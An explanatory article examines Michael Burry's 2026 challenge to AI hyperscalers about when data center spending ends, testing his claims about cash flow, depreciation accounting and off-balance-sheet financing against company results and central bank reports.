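# Michael Burry's question: when does AI data center spending end?

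## What Burry asked, and how data center spending reaches the accounts

In the mid-2020s a handful of American technology companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for artificial intelligence. A data center is a building full of servers, with its own cooling and power supply. Most of the money for an AI data center goes on GPUs, the processors used to train and run most AI models, and Nvidia makes most of those. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble says*, put the price of a one-gigawatt site at around $50 billion. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest fleets of data centers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and usually Oracle. Their spending on buildings, servers and chips is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on assets that last more than a year.

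Investors disagree about whether AI data center spending will ever pay for itself. One of the best-known doubters is Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In February 2026 he asked the companies when the spending would end.

### The posts of 21 and 22 February 2026

On 21 February, Burry asked on X, "When does the spending for AI data center buildout actually end?" He addressed the question, by stock ticker, to Oracle, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the machinery maker Caterpillar, "and all the rest". He told them that the buildout "is consuming all your cash flow", that they were borrowing, and that they were "financing in ways you never have".

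Most reports cut the post off at about that point, because X shortens long posts when another site embeds them. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms to Inflate* has the fullest text. In it, Burry guesses that the companies find the buildout "so urgent, because it scales", and asks, if so, "when does it end?" "Scales" is the industry's shorthand for the finding that a model gets better as its developer puts more computing power into it. Burry's point is that if more is always better, no company ever has enough, and none can stop while its rivals keep buying.

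Burry had made a similar point before, using the example of Hochschild-Kohn, a department store that Warren Buffett once invested in (Gairola, 2026, *'Big Short' Investor Michael Burry Draws Parallel Between Nvidia and This 1920s*). The store spent heavily on upgrades but still failed to set itself apart from its competitors. Burry suggested that AI spending could go the same way, with each company losing its edge as the others catch up.

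Burry then turned to the companies' accounting. "Now you are engaging in accounting tricks to hide expense, to protect earnings," he wrote, as quoted in *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting To Hide* (Mishra, 2026). He predicted that the companies would soon be "tortuously adjusting" their earnings in "sinister ways". Several reports softened his present-tense accusation into a possibility. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 (2026) reported that he wondered whether some companies might be adjusting their books, and *Michael Burry Questions AI Buildout* (Basu, 2026) reported that he warned companies might resort to tricks under enough pressure.

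The next day, 22 February, he wrote about the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a major speculative stock of the 1920s. Its shares fell about 98% in the early 1930s, "and yet radio's growth never slowed for many more decades". He said someone who had foreseen half a century of radio would still "have lost money on RCA". He tagged Nvidia, which was due to report quarterly results that Wednesday. In other posts that weekend, he listed his past market calls to answer people who said his timing was always off, and compared the data center buildout to the buildout of data networks around 2000.

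Some later summaries date this to March, probably because Basu's report, which other sites copied widely, is marked as updated on 5 March. The report's screenshots are from 22 February.

### Who is asking

Burry was born in 1971, trained as a physician and left medicine to run a hedge fund, Scion Capital. From 2005 he persuaded Goldman Sachs and other banks to sell him credit default swaps on bonds backed by risky mortgages. A credit default swap works like insurance. The holder pays a regular premium and collects if the debt isn't repaid. The premiums cost his fund money for years, and some of his investors demanded their money back. When the mortgages defaulted, he made about $100 million for himself and more than $700 million for his remaining investors. Michael Lewis told the story in *The Big Short*, and Christian Bale played Burry in the film.

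He closed that fund in 2008 and opened another, Scion Asset Management, in 2013. In November 2025 he wound it up and ended its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Krasnova, in *Going back to the old*, quotes him as complaining that regulation had "effectively gagged him". He gave another reason, more ruefully, in his letter to investors, reproduced in part in a forum thread titled *Michael Blurry of Big Short Fame Quits-Liquidates Hedge Fund*. He wrote that his sense of what securities were worth had not been "in sync with the markets" for some time.

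Within days he had started a paid newsletter, also called Cassandra Unchained, after the prophetess nobody believed. It cost $39 a month, and Krasnova, citing Reuters, reports that it had 21,000 paying subscribers in the first days. If that count is right, the newsletter brings in $8 million to $10 million a year before the platform's cut, depending on how many readers choose the cheaper annual rate. Much of what those readers pay for is Burry's case that AI is a bubble.

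He also had a financial stake in the outcome. Scion's last report of its holdings, for 30 September 2025, listed put options on Nvidia and on the data analytics company Palantir. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the share falls. The shares covered by these options had a market value of more than $1 billion. Headlines misleadingly reported that sum as the size of his bet, although the options cost a fraction of it. The Nvidia options covered one million shares, worth $187 million according to Quartz.

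Burry later said that those puts let him sell Nvidia at $110 until 17 December 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s How Michael Burry’s Shorts Are Doing So Far in 2026* (2026), published eight days before the first post. The shares were at about $187 at the end of September, so the options would pay at expiry only if the price had fallen by more than 40%. Benzinga's *Michael Burry Bets Against Nvidia, Says 'I Do Not See How That* reported that in January 2026 he told his readers he was shorting Nvidia (betting that its price would fall) because it was "simply the purest play" on AI. So when he tagged Nvidia in the RCA post, three days before its results, he had already told the public that he stood to gain if the shares dropped.

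*Überraschung* (Werther, 2026) reported that by 1 December 2026 Burry had closed most of his bets on falling prices and held a bet that Nvidia would rise. But *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long, but He Wants You to Read* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a review in which he described himself as only "temporarily almost entirely long", meaning invested for rising prices. Outsiders cannot fully check these positions because Scion has filed no holdings report since the one for September 2025, which leaves only the trades that Burry chooses to publish (INDmoney, 2026).

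This is a reason to check Burry's figures against the companies' accounts before repeating them, but it doesn't make him wrong. The companies have far more money at stake than he does, so their replies need checking too.

### Four claims and a question

The posts run several claims together, and it helps to take them apart, because some could be true and others false.

One is that the spending consumes the companies' cash. Burry wrote "all your cash flow", a strong claim that is easy to test. It can't apply to every company he named, because Nvidia sells the chips and Caterpillar sells generators and turbines, so the spending that uses up Amazon's cash is income to them.

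Burry also alleged that the buildout has pushed the companies into unusual financing, "in ways you never have". Big companies borrow all the time, so a bond issue by Microsoft or Alphabet would be little evidence of this. Testing the claim requires looking at the form of the borrowing as well as the amount.

Three months earlier, in November 2025, Burry had accused AI hyperscalers of using accounting to hide the cost. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated the understated expense at $176 billion over three years, according to CNBC's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*. CNBC could not independently confirm the practice and noted that the charge could be hard to prove because the rules leave companies so much room for judgment.

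The RCA post makes a different claim, about share prices. People who buy a technology's leading stock can lose nearly everything even if the technology does all that its believers hoped for. Burry had already argued this about Cisco, the networking equipment maker, in the first weekend of his newsletter. *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent in* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Cisco's shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000 and then lost more than 80%, though the internet kept growing. Burry's argument already grants that the technology succeeds, so the common replies that AI has become very good or that many people use it don't rebut it.

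Burry asked when the spending would end but gave no date in the February posts, so his question was not a forecast of a crash in 2026. His options did have a deadline, and in that sense he had committed himself to one. The word "end" is also imprecise. Servers wear out, so a company that keeps its data centers never stops buying equipment altogether. It makes more sense to read the question as asking when the spending will stop growing, or fall back to what the companies can comfortably pay for.

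The sellers gave no end date either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that the buildout was "going to last us many years to come", as Rogelberg reports. Burry came closer to a forecast in *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III* (Burry, 2026), a May issue of his newsletter. He conceded that demand for Nvidia's chips was strong, but attributed much of it to a phase of training and benchmarking "that will not last".

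### Following $6 billion through the accounts

To judge the claims about cash and accounting, a reader needs to know how one purchase appears in three places in a company's accounts. The example here uses an invented company and simple numbers.

Suppose a company pays $6 billion in full for servers on the first day of the year. It expects them to work for six years and to be worth nothing afterwards. Its business brings in $4 billion of cash every year after running costs. The example leaves out taxes and interest.

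The cash flow statement records money when it comes in or goes out, so the whole $6 billion appears in the first year and nothing more appears for these servers after that. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, though companies differ on whether to count leased equipment. In year one it is $4 billion minus $6 billion, or minus $2 billion.

On the income statement, which shows profit, the company spreads the $6 billion cost over six years because the servers help earn money in each of them. The yearly expense of $1 billion is called depreciation, and the six years are the servers' useful life. Profit in year one is $4 billion minus $1 billion, or $3 billion.

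The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a given day. The servers first appear on it at $6 billion, and their listed value falls by $1 billion a year until it reaches zero.

| Year | Free cash flow ($bn) | Depreciation ($bn) | Profit ($bn) | Servers on the balance sheet at year's end ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
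| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 6 | 18 | |

Over six years, profit and free cash flow both come to $18 billion, and they differ only in timing. In the first year, the company reports a profit of $3 billion even though it spent $2 billion more cash than it took in. This is how accounting rules are meant to work, and for a single purchase the gap closes by itself.

The gap closes much more slowly if the company keeps buying. Suppose it spends another $6 billion on servers every year and, to take a harsh case, the new servers bring in no extra money. Free cash flow is then minus $2 billion each year, which the company has to cover from savings or by borrowing. Depreciation starts at $1 billion and rises by $1 billion a year as the company adds more servers. Profit is therefore $3 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second, $1 billion in the third and zero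 in the fourth, and after that the company makes losses. Over the first three years, it reports a total profit of $6 billion while spending $6 billion more cash than it brings in.

Real companies buy servers because they expect more revenue, which can offset the added depreciation. In this example, each new batch has to bring in at least $1 billion a year, after running costs, to keep profit from falling. But depreciation still lags spending, and the lag lasts longer when spending grows every year, as the hyperscalers' has, because each year's depreciation mostly reflects the smaller purchases of earlier years.

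The chipmaker, by contrast, counts the full $6 billion as revenue as soon as it delivers. If the chips cost $2 billion to make, it reports $4 billion of profit in the year when the buyer reports only $1 billion of expense. Their combined profits rise by $3 billion before any customer has paid to use the servers. This example shows how the capex boom can raise profits across the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. Kawa, in *Michael Burry has some concerns about AI accounting*, names the boom as a big reason those profits have grown fast.

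Burry's accusation of trickery concerns the six-year useful life, which is the company's own estimate. Had the company chosen three years, it would have charged $2 billion a year, and its first-year profit would have been $2 billion instead of $3 billion. Profit in years four to six would have been higher, because no cost would be left to charge. The choice matters most if the servers stop earning early. If they become worthless after three years, a company using the six-year schedule still has them on its balance sheet at $3 billion and must record that whole sum as a loss at once, called a write-down.

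Friedman, who writes a finance newsletter, points out that free cash flow is the same whether a company depreciates its servers over three years or six, because the cash went out when it bought them. So even if Burry is right about the depreciation schedules, the full $6 billion appears in the cash flow statement for the year the company spent it. Burry's claim about cash is therefore easier to check than his claim about depreciation, because it doesn't depend on how long a GPU lasts.

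## Whether the spending is using up the companies' cash

Burry told the companies that the buildout "is consuming all your cash flow". Taken literally, this means a company spends at least as much on buildings, servers and chips as its operations bring in, leaving it with zero or negative free cash flow. This was an exaggeration for most of the companies when he wrote it in February 2026. By October it was true of Amazon over a full year and of Alphabet and Meta over the latest quarter, but still not of Microsoft.

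### What free cash flow leaves out

A company calculates operating cash flow by starting with its profit and reversing the entries that moved no cash, such as depreciation. It also adjusts for timing, since some customers haven't paid yet and some goods haven't been sold. American accounting rules don't define free cash flow, so companies have some choice about what to subtract from operating cash flow to calculate it, and that choice can turn a positive result into a negative one.

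Leases are one place where they differ. A finance lease is a rental contract so close to a purchase that the company records the equipment as its own and the future rent as a debt. Suppose the invented company from earlier leases its $6 billion of servers instead of buying them, and pays off $1 billion of the lease each year (again ignoring interest). Its business still brings in $4 billion a year.

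- If it subtracts only outright purchases, as Amazon (2026) does in its results, its first-year free cash flow is plus $4 billion.
- If it also subtracts the lease payments, it gets plus $3 billion. Meta does this, because it counts those payments as capex, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes.
- If an analyst counts the full value of the servers when they arrive, the figure is minus $2 billion, the same as for a purchase.

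Microsoft's headline capex includes finance leases, so subtracting it from operating cash gives the wrong free cash flow. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's latest results, the company's cash payments for property and equipment recently grew faster than its headline capex. Microsoft said this was because it pays for equipment some time after receiving it and because leases made up a smaller share of headline capex.

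Technology companies pay their staff partly in stock, which is a cost to shareholders but uses no cash, so it is not deducted from operating cash flow. Alphabet's stock pay came to $8.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet's free cash flow that quarter was minus $9.1 billion, and subtracting the stock pay would make it minus $17.7 billion. A strict investor would subtract it, because a company that wants to keep its share count steady has to spend cash buying shares back. But Burry's words were about cash, and on that reading stock pay would not be subtracted.

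The answer also depends on the period measured. Alphabet was $9.1 billion short in the third quarter but $19.7 billion ahead over twelve months. The longer period is useful because it smooths out one-time payments, but it can also hide a recent change. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $127.1 billion and its capex was $132.0 billion, leaving it almost $5 billion short. The twelve-month figure is positive only because it includes about $24.5 billion from the last quarter of 2025, which will drop out of the next twelve-month figure. Rijo calculates that Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by December to meet its 2026 plan. To avoid ending the year short, it would need $68 billion to $78 billion of operating cash in one quarter. Its operations brought in about $52 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so a negative year looks very likely.

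### The 2026 figures

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the spending plans of the four largest hyperscalers from their results. The table shows those plans, what the companies spent in the third quarter, and what they had left, all in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2026 capex plan, January–February | July | October | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Free cash flow, twelve months to September |
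|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | negative | −42.4 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 | +19.7 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 | about +85 together with Microsoft |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 | positive | about +85 together with Meta |
| Four companies | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 | over 210 | | +62.4 |

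The columns aren't fully comparable because Amazon's plan covers only cash purchases, while its third-quarter figure includes finance leases. The $85 billion for Meta and Microsoft is the combined total minus Amazon's and Alphabet's figures. Most of it is probably Microsoft's, because Meta's last two quarters add up to about minus $1.3 billion.

Third-quarter capex was 84% higher than a year earlier. Over the same year, the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell by almost $147 billion, from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion. Amazon accounts for about $57 billion of the drop and Alphabet for about $53 billion.

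Amazon's operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion, to $168.3 billion over twelve months, but its purchases of property and equipment, after sale proceeds and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion. As a result, its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Amazon names AI as the main reason for the increase in purchases, though not all of the spending is on AI, since the company's $220 billion plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

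Alphabet's bad quarter was partly due to timing. Its operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier, although its operating profit rose 30%. Taxes, unpaid customer bills, a larger inventory and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash, and management also mentioned paying a fine to the European Commission. Without that $17.4 billion, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. But some of the inventory is part of the AI boom, because Alphabet has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, and management said it was building up stock to supply those sales. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September.

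Meta's free cash flow has only recently turned negative, and the shortfall is small. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $0.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the third. Meta also took a $10 billion charge against third-quarter profit to settle a case about young users, but it will make the payments over about ten years, so much of the effect on cash is still ahead.

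### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft is the clearest exception to Burry's claim. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that the company kept positive free cash flow through the autumn and beat analysts' cash flow forecasts by a wide margin. It also describes a widening financial divide between the biggest AI spenders, as some of Microsoft's rivals turn to the capital markets.

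One reason is that Microsoft's spending is growing more slowly. Its third-quarter capex was 30% higher than a year earlier, compared with 80% at Meta, 114% at Alphabet and 118% at Amazon. Some of this restraint was unintended, as Microsoft spent $45.2 billion when analysts had expected $50.7 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes a report in which the finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter. It also cut its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because of the late deliveries, so the cut doesn't suggest that the company wants less capacity. Even if it spent an extra $5 billion a quarter, Microsoft would still be far from Amazon's position.

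Burry's sentence, by contrast, was already true of Oracle when he wrote it. In December 2025, two months before his post, Oracle reported that its capex over the previous twelve months had exceeded its operating cash flow by about $13 billion. Oracle earns far less cash than the other four companies, so it needs outside financing for a buildout that Microsoft can pay for out of income.

### February against October

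Dividing capex by operating cash flow shows how far each company had gone. At 100%, the spending takes all the cash.

| Company | Before Burry's post | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 89% (year to September 2025) | 125% (year to September 2026) |
| Alphabet | 53% (October–December 2025) | 121% (July–September 2026) |
| Meta | 65% (July–September 2025) | 106% (July–September 2026) |

So in February the buildout was taking roughly half of Alphabet's cash and two thirds of Meta's. The claim that it was taking all their cash was wrong for both companies but nearly right for Amazon, whose free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026 (Amazon, 2026). *AI's payback math* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon's twelve-month figure turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time since 2023.

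But the companies had published their 2026 spending plans about two weeks before Burry posted. Alphabet intended to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and its operations had brought in about $165 billion in 2025. Amazon intended to spend $200 billion, against operating cash of $148.5 billion in the year to March. Meta intended to spend $115 billion to $135 billion, and its operations would bring in about $120 billion at the pace of late 2025. Unless operating cash grew very quickly, these plans would use up all of it at Amazon and Alphabet, and perhaps at Meta. The companies then raised their plans. In July, for example, Alphabet raised its range from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, when analysts on average had expected $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

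Burry was therefore about two quarters early in saying that the spending was using up the companies' cash. The claim was false for most of the companies based on their accounts in February, but it was a good description of where their plans led.

### The reply: the money buys growth

On the October call with analysts, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said of the company's capex, "We can fund this plan," as Fitzgerald quotes him. He said it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity wasn't arriving that slowly.

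Jassy may well be right that Amazon can fund its plan, and that doesn't contradict Burry's claim that the cash was gone. Amazon's plan for 2026 is about $50 billion larger than the cash its operations brought in over the past twelve months, so some of the money has to come from savings, borrowing or selling shares.

A better reply is that a fast-growing business should have negative free cash flow. Amazon's operating cash flow is up 29% in a year, Alphabet's is up 13% over nine months despite the weak third quarter, and cloud revenue is growing quickly. If Amazon had held capex at the $128 billion it spent in 2025, it would have had about $40 billion left over. Its free cash flow was also negative as recently as 2023 and had recovered by the end of 2024. On this view, the companies are choosing to run a shortfall and could reverse it by building less.

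The strength of this reply depends on how much of the capex is for growth. A company that stopped expanding would still have to replace servers as they wore out or became too costly to run. That replacement spending is a cost of staying in business, like wages. Any capex above that buys extra capacity, which a company can stop buying without losing the business it already has.

Companies don't publish how much of their capex goes to replacement and how much to growth. Outsiders often use depreciation to estimate replacement spending, reasoning that it measures how much existing equipment wears out each year. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, against capex of $51.4 billion. By that measure, about five sixths of the spending was for growth, and Alphabet had almost $34 billion left in the quarter after replacing worn-out equipment. The claim that AI is using up all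 of Alphabet's cash would then be badly misleading.

But $8.4 billion is probably too low, because depreciation lags behind spending that is growing this fast. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. A year of buying at that rate adds about $5.6 billion to quarterly depreciation, or two thirds of the present total. If the equipment lasts only three years, it adds about $11 billion. The replacement cost therefore depends on how long AI chips stay useful, which is what Burry and the companies disagree about. Microsoft's replacement cost is probably rising too, since about 75% of its capex now goes to short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year ago.

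Even someone with the full purchase records would struggle to separate spending on replacement from spending on growth. If a company swaps an old rack of chips for one with four times the computing power, part of the price replaces lost capacity and part adds new capacity, but no rule determines the split. Competition makes the distinction harder still, as in Burry's department store example. If Alphabet must buy the latest chips to stop customers leaving for Amazon, the purchase appears as growth in the accounts, but it is effectively replacement because Alphabet could cut it only by giving up existing business.

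The only clear test would be for one of these companies to cut its capex sharply and see whether its revenue held up, and none of the four has tried that during the AI boom. Until one does, the reply is plausible for a good part of the spending and unproven for the rest. It is weaker for the near future than for the long run, because the companies have signed contracts for equipment and data center space that they can't simply cancel.

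### What investors made of the October results

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates made during the day of the loss in market value ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion. Chittum calls it the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% in after-hours trading that evening, and D'Innocenzio reports that investors were worried about how fast it was using up its cash. Shares of Microsoft, which still had cash to spare, had risen about 4% after hours the day before.

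Meta's shares rose more than 5% after hours on 21 October, even though its free cash flow had also just turned negative and it had raised the bottom of its spending range. This suggests the market wasn't simply coming round to Burry's view. Meta had beaten revenue forecasts, while Alphabet and Amazon had both missed them, and Alphabet's search business grew 12% when analysts expected 15%. Investors seem willing to accept negative free cash flow as long as the older businesses that pay for the buildout are doing well, but to see the same spending as much more dangerous when those businesses slow down.

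### The $2 trillion statement

Burry has also said that the combined revenues of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia are less than $2 trillion. The latest annual reports available when he posted in February 2026 show a total above $2 trillion.

| Company | Financial year ended | Revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | December 2025 | 716.9 |
| Apple | September 2025 | 416.2 |
| Alphabet | December 2025 | 402.8 |
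| Microsoft | June 2025 | 281.7 |
| Meta | December 2025 | 201.0 |
| Nvidia | January 2025 | 130.5 |
| Total | | 2,149.1 |

The statement is wrong by about $150 billion, or 7%, possibly because he used slightly old figures. Until Amazon, Alphabet and Meta reported their 2025 results in late January and early February, their latest annual figures were for 2024. With those figures, the total for the six companies is about $1.98 trillion.

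Some of this revenue is the companies paying each other. Nvidia's largest customers include the other companies on the list, and Amazon's cloud business has Meta and Nvidia among its customers. But the statement is still wrong with Nvidia left out entirely, because the other five companies' revenue adds up to $2.02 trillion.

The total is also out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of $486 billion, an annual rate of about $1.95 trillion, excluding Apple and Nvidia. Burry would have done better to compare revenue with spending. That quarter, the four companies' capex was 43% of their revenue, and Alphabet's share had risen from 23% to 40% in a year.

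## Borrowing, leases and commitments behind the buildout

Burry also told the companies they were "financing in ways you never have". He was right that the sums had grown enormously and that some of the methods were new, especially Meta's. But most of the methods are old, such as renting buildings and sharing projects with outside investors.

Some kinds of funding are much easier for a shareholder to see than others. The table runs from the most visible to the least.

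| Form of funding | Where it appears in the user's accounts | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | On the balance sheet, as debt | Over $305 billion of new bonds from the hyperscalers |
| Leases already begun | On the balance sheet, as a lease liability | Roughly $1 trillion at nine companies, including long-term borrowing |
| Leases signed but not begun | In the notes only | $1.3 trillion at five companies |
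| Purchase commitments | In the notes only | $1.9 trillion at five companies |
| Joint ventures that own a data center | The user's own stake is on its balance sheet, the venture's debt usually isn't | About $27 billion of debt for Meta's Louisiana project |

### Bonds

The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

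The Federal Reserve examined all debt tied to advanced computing, not just the hyperscalers' debt. It found more than $680 billion of new debt by October, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Advanced computing's share of investment-grade borrowing outside the financial sector rose from under 6% to about 31%.

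Seven large technology companies now have around $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. Fed governor Michael Barr expected them to pass that level by the end of the year, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts them above it by midyear. This debt supports Burry's claim only through its size.

### Leases and purchase contracts

When a company rents a data center, American accounting rules require it to record the promised rent as a liability once it can start using the building. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal analysis, puts nine companies' off-balance-sheet AI commitments at about $3 trillion, around three times their recorded lease liabilities and long-term borrowing.

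But a hyperscaler often signs a lease years before the building is ready. Suppose the invented company from earlier agrees in 2026 to rent a data center for ten years at $1 billion a year, starting in 2029. The lease stays off its balance sheet until 2029, and the $10 billion commitment appears only in the notes. The company then records a liability somewhat below $10 billion, because accounting rules discount future payments.

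The developer can use the signed lease to borrow against the promised rent before 2029 and pay for construction with the loan. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) describes owners of data centers and chips borrowing this way from banks, bond investors and private credit funds. So the debt exists from the start, but the developer owes it.

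A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, such as chips, electricity or computing capacity. Alphabet has the most. Fitzgerald quotes its management as reporting $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not begun, for a total of $1.08 trillion. The total was $902 billion a quarter earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. It grew by about $174 billion in three months, more than three times Alphabet's capital spending over the same period.

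Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised $1.3 trillion in future rent and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg tally of their disclosures summarized in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Meta's share was more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data center leases that hadn't begun, with some payments stretching over 30 years.

Not all of this is for AI. Meta's figure includes consumer gadgets, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licenses. Microsoft updates its purchase figures only once a year, so Bloomberg used June's.

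Three central banks published their own totals in November 2026. The totals overlap so heavily that adding them would count the same contracts several times.

| Who counted | Companies | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases not begun, purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| European Central Bank | The same seven and Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |
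| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Off-balance-sheet commitments and existing debt | Just over $4 trillion |

*Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes what the Bank of England's total includes, and *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies. The Fed published its count in a new section on data center borrowing, which none of its five previous stability reports had. The new section gives some support to Burry, who had raised the subject nine months earlier.

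### Why a commitment is not a debt

Accounting rules keep purchase commitments off the balance sheet because both sides still have obligations to meet. A borrower has already received the money and only has to repay it, whereas Alphabet owes Nvidia for chips only if Nvidia delivers them, and Alphabet can then use the chips to earn money. For similar reasons, a household that signs a two-year rental contract doesn't think of itself as 24 months' rent in debt.

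The $3 trillion also counts payments at face value, though they are due over decades. At an interest rate of 5%, a company could meet a $1 billion bill due in 20 years by setting aside about $377 million today. The Fed warns that its total is "not directly comparable" with debt.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, recalculated the Fed's number from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. This consisted of $1.14 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, $1.93 trillion in purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion in guarantees for other companies. Nearly all of the total is therefore the seven companies' own future rent and purchases. The guarantees are about 4% of it, and the seven would have to pay them only if the companies they guaranteed failed to meet their obligations.

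How much a company could avoid paying by cancelling depends on the contract. A tenant normally owes rent for the whole initial term even if the building stands empty, though it can decline to renew. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses it. Ordinary equipment orders are often less binding, and a buyer may be able to postpone or cancel them for a fee. The headline totals combine all these commitments, so they don't measure what Alphabet would save if it stopped building now.

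The ECB calls hyperscalers' commitments to pay for other companies' data centers and chips "debt-like in economic terms". That description fits fixed leases and take-or-pay contracts, because a company that must pay regardless is in much the same position as a borrower. It fits less well when the company can still cancel the order.

In the ECB's bad scenario, AI earnings disappoint while the debt for the buildout gradually moves onto the companies' balance sheets, which would hurt their credit ratings. The leases will move there regardless of earnings as the buildings open. The danger is that the companies could take on these liabilities just as the income meant to cover them falls short.

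### Meta's Louisiana project, step by step

The best example of a new way of financing data centers is Hyperion, a campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta had already started construction when it brought in a partner in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) called the partnership the largest private capital deal on record.

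Meta put the land and unfinished buildings for its Hyperion data center into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, took 80% and contributed about $7 billion in cash, according to Converge Digest's *Meta and Blue Owl Form $27B JV for Hyperion AI Data Center*. Meta kept 20%, continued to manage the project and received a one-time payment of $3 billion.

Lenders supplied around nine tenths of the money for Meta's joint venture with Blue Owl, based on Bloomberg's report that Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) puts the bond at $27.3 billion and names the vehicle involved as Beignet Investor. The bond manager PIMCO and a few others bought the bonds in a private sale. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025) confirms that the sale was private.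 The bonds had an A+ rating but paid 6.58%, a high yield for that rating.

Meta will start renting the campus in 2029. Meta says the initial term is four years, with options to extend. 金融界 reports that the extensions could bring the total to 20 years. Meta has disclosed an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year.

That isn't nearly enough to repay the lenders. Interest on $27.3 billion at 6.58% is about $1.8 billion a year, or $7.2 billion over the four years. Even if all the rent left after interest went toward the loan, the lenders would still be owed about $22 billion in 2033. They are relying on Meta to renew the lease, or on its guarantee if it leaves.

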